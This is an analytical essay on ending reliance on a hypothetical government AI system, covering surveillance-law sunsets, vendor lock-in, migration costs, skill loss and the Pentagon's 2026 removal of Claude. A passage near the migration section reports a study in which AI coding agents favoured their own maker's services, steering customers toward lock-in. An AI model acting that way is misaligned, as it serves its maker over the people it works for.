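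American surveillance law is a closer match for the problem of dependence, because officials have said at every deadline that the country can't safely do without these surveillance powers. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress first extended the deadline by a few months. In March 2006 it renewed all sixteen and made fourteen of them permanent, according to a Federalist Society paper. It then repeatedly extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists new end dates in February 2010, February 2011, May 2011, June 2015, December 2019 and March 2020.

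The short extensions are the best evidence that lawmakers were putting off a decision. A four-year renewal may mean that they considered a power and judged it worth keeping. An extension of two or three months suggests that they had not decided and wanted to do so later, although they may also have been close to a deal.

Renewal is not inevitable. The three powers lapsed for a day in June 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made one of them notorious, and Congress revived them with new limits. They expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed them. Even then, they remained available for investigations that had begun before the end date.

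Something similar happened in 2026 to Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date and set a new one at every renewal. In April 2026, plans to renew it for five years and for eighteen months both failed in the House in one night. Shortly after 2 a.m., members agreed to extend it by ten days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026).

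A further extension ran to 12 June. That week the House rejected another temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law expired. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes the final refusal largely to a quarrel over President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. A sunset clause ends a law unless legislators agree to renew it, so Congress ended this one by failing to agree, without ever deciding that the country could do without the programme.

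But the surveillance continued, because a court had approved a year of collection in March and the law allowed existing orders to run until they expired. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. In November the new intelligence director testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The director still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began refusing to cooperate. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress began, and one of them thought it could pass only as part of a larger bill.

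When the court's approval runs out, the government can fall back on an older procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the government would generally have to get a separate court order for each target, showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), so the older procedure could hardly replace it. On 6 June, six days before the law expired, two senior senators wrote to the administration asking which intelligence it might lose and how else it could collect it.

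Lawmakers probably found it easier to let Section 702 lapse because they knew that nothing would stop that night. A similar clause in the law on CAS could keep benefit awards and grid schedules approved before 31 December in force until they run out. Parliament could then let the term end without cutting off anyone's payments, and CAS might go on administering those awards for another year. Without such a clause, a deadlocked parliament would face missed payments and possible blackouts in January, and would very likely pass an extension.

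## Vendor lock-in and the technical work of moving to a successor

If parliament lets the term end, somebody still has to move the work of CAS to another system. The deferral model treated the cost of this as a single figure, 10 billion, but that figure covers several separate jobs. The country can reuse more of its old work in some of them than in others.

| Part of the move | What carries over | What people have to redo |
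|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Most of the wording | Instructions that relied on the old model's habits |
| Agent workflows | Written procedures | Anything trained into the old model |
| Connections to other software | The other software | Adapters for the successor's formats |
| Data and memory | Original records, fixed-format tables | Search indexes, and often the old model's own notes |
| Permissions | The rules on who may do what | Every credential |
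| Testing | Past cases | The trial itself, and the marking of doubtful answers |
| Security certification | Evidence about unchanged parts | Approval of the successor |
| Staff training | Knowledge of the law and the work | Habits built around the old system |

### Prompts, workflows and connections

Developers steer a language model with prompts, written instructions that they adjust until a particular model responds well. Prompts carry over to a new model better than one might expect. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Its old prompts passed every test on the original model, and they passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. After the firm rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

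Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, report a similar result for a larger system, a question-answering service at the software firm Verint that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff. When its model, Claude 3 Haiku, approached retirement, the old prompt worked well on several replacements, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. Results from controlled tests are more mixed. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of others by 1.4% on average, while in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved results and 16 made them worse.

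These averages don't show that some individuals end up worse off. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade search results. One newer version of Google's Gemini graded better overall than its predecessor, but it got wrong 5.7% of the items that the older version had got right. If CAS had decided 3 million awards correctly, a successor with the same rate would give 171,000 of those people a wrong decision, even if it made fewer mistakes in total.

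Agents also rely on workflows, stored procedures that specify which steps to take and which tools to use. In *SkillCraft* (2026), procedures written by Claude worked every time for four models, though on only eight tasks. *HarnessNet* (2026) found that workflows developed with one model helped two others. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) also found that transferred procedures help, but less than ones developed for the new model.

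Moving to a successor is harder if developers have trained a model to suit a particular workflow. *DCAS* (2026) tested four such coding models in four agent programs, and each did worse in at least one program it had not been trained with.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) used public GitHub records of software changes to measure how much code these moves take. The median move added 6 lines if the application only sent prompts, 63 if it used agents, 155 if it searched its own documents, and 693 if its developers had trained the model further. CAS is far bigger than most of these applications, but even 693 lines is very little, so most of the 10 billion would probably go on things other than code.

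CAS also exchanges data with banks, employers and power stations. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that suppliers use their own formats for calling outside tools, so changing suppliers requires new adapters. In 94% of the applications that Kim studied, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code. About 3% had a layer designed to make models interchangeable, but these applications were no more likely than the others to move before the old model shut down.

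### Records and memory

A successor can read benefit claims and tax returns if the ministry has kept them in a standard format. Notes that CAS has written for its own later use are harder to move.

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small open models the same 48 invented histories and compared ways of storing them. Accuracy hardly changed when one model inherited facts that the other had stored in a fixed format. When it inherited free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the inherited notes. Without the original history, they never recovered 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the history, they reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction.

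Both models were far weaker than anything a government would use now, so these effects may not be the same size in CAS. But if CAS left a fact out of its notes and the ministry deleted the original file, a better model can't restore it.

The ministry may not know what there is to export. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) questioned commercial AI assistants in detail and found about 21% more stored memory than users could see in the memory settings. *PromptPET* (2026) reports that recent products increasingly let users export memory and import it elsewhere. However, users cannot easily check that an export is complete.

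Some apparent costs of moving data are temporary. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a long history to a new provider cost up to 26 times as much as resending it to the old one, because the old provider charged much less to reuse text it had recently processed. Without that discount, the new provider was about 44% cheaper.

### Testing, approval and staff

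Testing takes human time because automatic grading is unreliable. At Verint, the best automatic grader accepted about 38% of the wrong answers on the firm's own test set. Three people marked a sample of answers by hand, and the team used their marks to estimate how far to trust the grader. Later migrations can reuse this work. But the answers to Verint's questions were in a document, whereas the ministry would often have to debate the right decision.

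An approval process can rule out a successor before anyone tests it. Verint's internal vetting for bias, data location, licensing and cost had already excluded many models. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) argues that established suppliers have a strong advantage in regulated industries because they have spent years collecting certificates and audit records that a newcomer can't quickly reproduce. Recertification was also an issue in the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026.

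Permissions are easy to overlook. CAS can read tax files, order payments and send instructions to power stations, and each of these rights belongs to a particular account. The ministry shouldn't copy them all to the successor, because over eight years CAS has probably collected some it no longer needs. Somebody has to review them, and the people who granted the older rights may have left.

Staff know which CAS warnings they can ignore and how to phrase a request so it goes through. With a new system, they have to learn this again while claims keep arriving. The migration studies measure code, accuracy and prices, so they give no figures for retraining staff or reissuing permissions.

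### Why suppliers sell cheaply at first

Switching costs also affect what the country pays for CAS. Klemperer's *Competition when Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995) and Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) set out the standard theory. Once customers find it costly to leave, their supplier can charge them more. Suppliers expect this, so they compete hard for new customers and may sell to them at a loss.

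Suppose running the services costs any supplier 20 billion per term, and leaving a supplier costs the country 10 billion. At the end of the first term, a rival must charge at least 20 billion to cover its costs, so the incumbent can charge almost 30 billion and still be cheaper than switching. Suppliers who foresee this profit of 10 billion will bid as little as 10 billion for the first term. Ignoring interest, the country pays 40 billion over two terms, the same as it would pay if switching were free.

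Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can sometimes make up for lock-in this way, but they think lock-in more often weakens competition and favours incumbents. Politics makes the problem worse, because the government that signs the first contract gets the discount and a later one pays the higher price.

If suppliers believe the term limit will hold, they will bid 20 billion for the first term because they expect no profit from a second. The country then pays 50 billion over two terms, including the cost of switching. A bid of 10 billion is therefore a warning that the supplier expects an extension, although the supplier may also be bidding low to impress customers in other countries.

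Lock-in can also weaken supervision during the term. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a customer who can monitor an AI supplier for faults. Evidence of a fault is less useful to a customer who can't credibly threaten to leave, so a locked-in customer monitors less, and the supplier then spends less on preventing harm. In a worked example with invented numbers, the probability of harm is 37% when switching is very costly and 27% when it is much cheaper. Combining cheaper switching with strong independent audits reduces the probability to zero. The mechanism suggests that a ministry unable to leave CAS may reach the end date knowing less about its faults than one that could leave.

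### How often customers leave

Customers rarely leave, but that alone doesn't prove they are locked in, because satisfied customers also stay. Greenstein (1993) tried to separate the two explanations in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, using US federal agencies' purchases of mainframe computers. Agencies tended to buy again from the same supplier even after he controlled for the likely reasons they first chose it. Compatibility with the machines they already owned also affected their choice.

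Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its 2025 cloud market investigation that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, and it identified both technical and commercial barriers. Businesses seem to change AI suppliers more often. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which 11% of corporate teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from an existing supplier.

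Even customers who have to replace a retired model mostly stay with the same supplier. Among the applications in Kim's study whose developers named a new model, only 8% were moved to a different supplier after the original one retired the old model. For about 16%, developers added a second supplier and kept the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to switch suppliers than those whose applications had not.

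*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in mid-2025, although they cost around six times as much as open models that performed about 90% as well. The paper treats this as evidence of switching costs, but changing models on OpenRouter is fairly easy, so customers may have wanted the better performance. The paper also reports that a startup called Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, so some customers do leave when the saving is large enough.

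A firm date with long notice seems to make customers prepare. Kim estimates that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown, though some of these applications may no longer have been in use. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had two to four months' notice, but only 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Leaving that service required a proper rewrite, which may also have made developers plan ahead. When Google postponed the retirement of a Gemini model by two months, users didn't rush to move before either the old date or the new one, as one would expect if they don't take a movable date seriously.

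### The EU's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act is meant to make it easier to leave a cloud provider. Customers can end a contract with at most two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, according to PYMNTS. Providers have had to reduce their switching charges since January 2024, and Taylor Wessing's *The Data Act* (2024) explains that these charges will generally be banned from 12 January 2027.

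TechRound reports that Google has dropped its fees for customers who run work on two clouds in parallel, which goes further than the law requires. A country running CAS and its successor side by side would benefit.

But providers can still charge for ending a fixed-term contract early. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus amendments would expressly allow proportionate penalties for this. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it remains unclear which other charges will be allowed after January 2027, and how much a provider must do to help a customer get equivalent service elsewhere.

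The amendments would also exempt many custom-made services from most of the switching rules if the customer signed before 12 September 2025, though Taylor Wessing notes that switching charges would still be phased out for them. An old contract for a system like CAS could easily fall under this exemption. Even without the exemption, the ministry would still have to pay for its own trials and retraining, because the law mainly limits what the old supplier can charge and how it can obstruct a move.

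### When AI does the migration

Moving to a successor may soon become much cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people stay with banks, payroll systems and similar services mainly because leaving is a hassle. Someone has to move the records, redirect the payments and tell everyone concerned. AI agents can take over these tasks because they have clear tests of success. The agents can match up data formats, test the connections, and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. Catalini and colleagues expect this to push switching costs towards zero.

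AI agents have become much better at programming. On a test made from real bug reports and feature requests, early agents solved about 14% of the tasks in 2024, and the leading ones solved about 80% by May 2026. Klotz says that small teams using agents can deliver working applications in days or weeks, where large teams once needed months. A 2024 estimate of the time needed to rebuild the connections to CAS would therefore probably be too high. But Klotz also says that agents have trouble connecting many systems at once and moving old systems whose rules nobody wrote down. A system that has run three public services for eight years is likely to pose both difficulties.

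This could change what officials do. In the earlier example with a hundred users, each unprepared user added 80 million to the cost of replacing CAS. If AI cut that to 8 million, replacement would cost 2.8 billion with nobody prepared, instead of 10 billion. That is just above the 2.5 billion at which the impatient official would act on time. The outcome would then depend on whether AI could also reduce the 2 billion the country pays even if every user is ready.

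Certification and trials probably make up a large part of that sum, and cheaper code doesn't reduce their cost much. Catalini and colleagues themselves argue that AI reduces the cost of doing work faster than the cost of checking it. New software is easiest to check when it only has to behave like the old version, but a successor to CAS shouldn't copy CAS's mistakes, and nobody has a complete list of them. Klotz adds that makers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code, so the ministry would be liable if a payment system failed.

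Catalini and colleagues also expect two kinds of lock-in to survive. One comes from history the customer can't export, such as the past interactions that improve a supplier's model. The other comes from coordination, because one customer can't make everyone else move. Agents ease the coordination problem by letting people use two services at once, as many already do with social networks. But two systems can't both control the same power station, so the grid operator and the power companies all have to change over at the same time.

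People may also use AI to migrate but still not migrate any earlier. An AI coding assistant was listed as co-author on 43% of the software changes that Kim matched to a retirement, yet most migrations still came after the shutdown. Kim doesn't compare developers who used assistants with those who didn't, so the assistants may have helped somewhat.

Finally, the most convenient migration tool may come from the incumbent's maker, because CAS already has access to the connections and records, and staff already use its maker's software. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write code for tasks that several companies' services could handle. When the models worked as agents, all seven affiliated models chose services from their own maker or a close partner more often than unaffiliated models did, by up to 39 percentage points. Listing the alternatives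 in the prompt didn't remove the bias. In the strongest case, once the first file used the affiliated company's services, those services made up about 90% of the use in later, unrelated files.

Catal and colleagues measured only which services the models chose, and they don't claim that anyone intended the bias. Their tasks also left the choice open, whereas an order to replace CAS would name the successor. The danger is in the smaller decisions that the order leaves out, such as where to store logs or which service checks identities. If the maker's agents choose the maker's own services for these, the ministry could finish the migration and still be unable to cancel its contract with the maker. The ministry could instead use the rival's agents, since the rival wants the move to succeed, but they may well tie the ministry to the rival's services in the same way.

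## Knowledge lost when the incumbent leaves

The ministry could finish the migration, cancel the maker's contract and still find in January that nobody knows how to do part of the work. The ministry's knowledge is in records it can export, patterns CAS has learned, and the skills of people who used to do the job.

Records may be missing because somebody deleted them or never wrote them down. Copying existing records may take only days or weeks, but to replace a missing one, officials have to go back to the claimant, the employer or the power station.

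The patterns are partly in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and partly in the logs and notes that CAS has built up while working. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) draws this distinction and studies relationships in which people can't reconstruct the shared history without the AI's help. For instance, CAS may have learned that frost after a wet week tends to overload one part of the grid, although no document mentions it. The country loses this knowledge when it loses access to the model. A successor can relearn the pattern from the grid operator's data if the operator kept it. Otherwise, relearning it may take several more winters.

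People lose skills while CAS is still in place, and its removal mostly reveals that loss. Rebuilding the skills could take years, and the people who could teach them may have retired.

### How quickly organisations forget

The best measurements come from factories. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Yards needed fewer hours per ship as they built more of them. To find out how long this benefit lasted, the study treated a yard's knowledge as a stock that keeps a fraction λ (lambda) of its value each month and grows with new output:

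knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + new output

They estimated λ at about 0.75. A yard that stopped building ships would therefore retain about 3% (0.75¹²) of its knowledge after a year. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) reexamined the Liberty ships with new data and found much slower forgetting.

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) also found a loss of knowledge, at a slower rate, in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. Lockheed's knowledge shrank by about 4% a month, or 39% a year, and each aircraft took more labour again after the company slowed production in the mid-1970s. At that rate, a benefits office that closed eight years ago would have about 2% of its knowledge left. This extrapolates a long way from aircraft assembly, and the benefit rules are at least written down, but even half that rate would leave less than a quarter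 of the knowledge.

Written instructions preserve only part of what experienced staff know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories about know-how that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American bomb, but the Soviet programme still took about four years to build one, while the original took about three. Britain took about five, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. Shortages of uranium and money also slowed these programmes, so the times are only a rough guide to the importance of know-how. The designers also said that it took experience to tell when a result from their computer simulations was wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped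 for long enough, a later team would have to reinvent some of the know-how.

Something like this happened with a material in American warheads, code-named Fogbank. When the weapons programme needed a new batch in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and almost all of its experts had left, as the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Engineers eventually discovered that the original material had worked because of an impurity, which the modern process removed. This was missing from the records because nobody had known it. CAS may rely on similar accidents, such as a data feed that has always arrived an hour late.

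### When experienced legislators have to leave

US state legislatures show who gains influence when an institution loses experienced people on a fixed date. Twenty-one states adopted term limits for legislators in the early 1990s, though some never took effect. John Carey, Richard Niemi and Lynda Powell surveyed legislators across the country in 1995 and again, with Gary Moncrief, in 2002. They found that term limits hardly changed what kind of people won seats. But legislators' impression was that governors and state agencies gained influence over legislation, while party leaders and committee chairs lost it.

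*Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (Kousser, 2005) reports that legislatures with term limits had less say over the budget in negotiations with the governor and produced less innovative policies.

Michigan had some of the strictest term limits, six years in the House and eight in the Senate. Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson and colleagues interviewed its legislators before and after the limits removed the veterans. New House members relied more on lobbyists for information. Legislators also put less effort into monitoring state agencies, and some didn't realise this was part of their job. In 2022, Michigan's voters changed the rule so that members can spend up to twelve years in one chamber.

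Evidence from other states is mixed on whether lobbyists gain when incumbents leave. Lobbyists know more than new members do, but they also lose relationships that took years to build. The evidence that governors and agencies gain is stronger.

If CAS leaves, several groups could gain influence as the agencies and lobbyists did. The officials who managed its contract know which complaints were serious. Consultants know how the connections work, and power companies know how CAS scheduled their stations. All of them can help the successor's team, but a power company might describe the CAS practices that earned the company money as essential and leave out the others. The maker is in the strongest position because it can sell advice on the handover while hoping to win the contract back.

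Unlike a new legislator, a successor AI starts with a general knowledge of tax law and electrical engineering and lacks mainly local knowledge, so the country loses less when it replaces CAS than a legislature loses when its veterans leave. But the country could easily lose oversight, as Michigan did, because officials who have learned over eight years where CAS tends to go wrong won't know where to look for errors in its successor.

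### Working without AI after relying on it

If the successor fails, the country has to rely on its own people. Whether they can cope depends partly on whether they have lost their skills through working with AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations without the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

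The study had no control group. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that the study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, also treats its result as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

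| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result was different because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish drop may therefore have come from a habit, such as scanning the screen less actively, that fades once doctors stop using the AI.

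The trial is too small to rule out a loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. But the study ran for three years, and doctors may have improved with experience, which could hide a loss.

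All of these doctors also kept doing colonoscopies. The tax assessors whom CAS replaced stopped assessing returns altogether, so their loss is probably greater.

Shorter experiments mostly measure habit. Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people fraction problems, gave some of those people a chatbot that had the answers, and then removed the chatbot without warning (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the better controlled of two such experiments, with a final sample of 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. The drop was mostly among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers.

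People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The participants had probably practised less and become used to quick answers, and their pay didn't depend on getting the problems right. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also notes that such experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

When pay did depend on performance, the drop didn't appear. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse. In a trial with about 100 law students, reported in National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?*, those who had used AI to summarise the legal sources did better at the next step without it. But both trials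 tested people straight away on material the AI had just helped them with, so they too provide little evidence about lasting skill.

The risk seems greater for people who are still learning. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 programming students took a quiz on work they had just done. Those who had used AI scored 41%, and the others scored 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The AI group had learned less to begin with, rather than forgetting faster.

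Results over longer periods conflict. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which students who had studied with a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. It also describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had asked the AI for explanations, but they chose to use it that way and may have been better students anyway.

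*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. After the release of ChatGPT, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Programmers who had also qualified for contests that ban AI showed no clear difference. Yao had to infer AI use from patterns such as solving more problems at the first attempt, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

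In the three-month trial most relevant to a ministry, David Autor and six Google researchers gave some of 133 working patent lawyers an AI drafting tool, then asked all of them to review an application without it. According to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, gains on this review were concentrated among lawyers with at least seven years' experience. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average. Only 91 lawyers finished the study, and Google paid for it.

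If this pattern holds elsewhere, the veterans at the benefits ministry may keep their skills for years, while people who joined after CAS arrived may never have acquired them. The ministry could then lose those skills when the veterans retire. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* warns that firms are already hiring fewer juniors because AI does the routine work that used to train them. The tax authority in the imagined country has hired no assessors for eight years.

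Working with AI can also make people look more capable than they are. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* that consultants trained to do data science with ChatGPT did better than a control group at the tasks, but no better at answering technical questions afterwards without it. A ministry that judged its staff by what they produce with CAS would overestimate how well they could do the work without it.

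Sudden outages reveal more about people's dependence on an AI than about their skills. *AIDA* (2026), a study based on a register of AI outages, found that traders set up about a third fewer new private trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain during OpenAI outages, while existing programs traded as usual. New work picked up again afterwards, so people had probably waited. Yao mentions a call centre where staff still handled chats faster during outages than before they had the AI, which suggests they had learned something from it.

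None of these studies covers people who have left a job to a machine for eight years. Older research that Gan and Gan review suggests that unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones, and that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking that manual flight requires. The grid crew may therefore still know how to operate the switches but be slow to work out why the power is failing.

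Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain people can't replace a reserve of people who are already competent. Suppose the tax authority needs at least 100 competent assessors at all times, loses 10% of them a year, and takes four years to train new ones. If it starts training only when CAS fails, it must already have 137 assessors. That number will fall to 123 after one year, 111 after two and 100 after three, and the first trainees will be ready in the fourth year.

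A better AI can make this reserve smaller. In a numerical example by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%. Because human skill adds little while the excellent checker works, the organisation saves money by letting its staff stop practising. These numbers come from assumptions, but the same incentive led the benefits ministry to close its offices.

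### Keeping the old model in an archive

At least as far as forgetting goes, an AI system's knowledge is much easier to keep than a person's. A retiring official leaves with years of judgement, but the ministry could store the weights and memory of CAS and restart a copy whenever it had a question. Stored weights don't lose 4% of what they hold every month. They also change the problem that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because anyone with the files can copy what CAS has learned, even though nobody can write it all down.

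Officials could also question a copy far more thoroughly than they could a former colleague. To find out how CAS treated irregular incomes, they could take a real claim, raise the income in small steps and see where the award changes. After testing enough claims, they could write the pattern down as a rule, check it against the law and give it to the successor. This would work well for benefits, because most of the facts of a case fit on a form and an answer can usually wait a day.

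Asking the copy why it made a past decision is less reliable, because the explanation is new text and may not describe what produced the decision.

The copy's knowledge also stops at its last update. If a tenth of the benefit rules changed every year, only about 59% of the rules CAS used would be unchanged after five years. Knowledge of the grid could go out of date faster, because every new power station changes how electricity flows. The grid crew also has no time to consult an archive in an emergency.

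The state also has to be able to run the copy. If only the maker has the weights, the archive is available only as long as the maker cooperates, and the maker gains influence much like that of Michigan's lobbyists. Even with the weights, the ministry would need suitable hardware, the surrounding software and the databases that CAS consulted. Without them, the copy might give different answers from the original.

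Most importantly, someone has to know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong, as the weapons designers had to with their simulations. An official who has never assessed a tax return may be unable to do either. An archive is therefore a poor substitute for people who still have some of the skill, and works best alongside them.

Consulting the archived copy could even keep the country dependent on CAS. Suppose the ministry decides 3 million claims a year and officials refer the hardest 1%, or 30,000, to the copy. If they turn its answers into written guidance and refer only 3,000 the next year, they are learning from it. But if they still refer 30,000 in the fifth year, CAS is still making the hardest decisions, with no end date and probably less supervision than before, because it has officially been replaced.

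## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In February 2026 the US government gave its armed forces six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This is the closest real test so far of an ordered replacement. The armed forces relied on Claude in a war that began the day after the order, and many of the people who worked with it wanted to keep it. In October, about five weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

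### The dispute and the order

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who decides what the military may do with an AI model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in the resulting lawsuit, recounts the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that the law already prohibits the uses that worried Anthropic. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official added that the boundaries were too unclear for the military to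 negotiate case by case. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon, similarly arguing that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations. The restrictions were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon may not yet have decided whether it could manage without Claude, since it was threatening both to remove it and to keep it by force.

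Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth allowed six months to move its work to another provider. "This decision is final," Hegseth wrote, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

News reports give three dates for the formal designation, probably because it took three steps. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon notified Anthropic on 4 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It told the public on 5 March, as Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

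CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a 6 March memo from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. The memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products on Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical operations with no viable alternative, so expense or inconvenience was not enough. The ban covered everything Anthropic makes, so updating to a newer Claude would not comply.

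### What the military relied on

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Late that year, Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The vetting for Anthropic's top-secret clearance alone took 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. When the order to remove Claude came, no rival had a model running on the classified systems.

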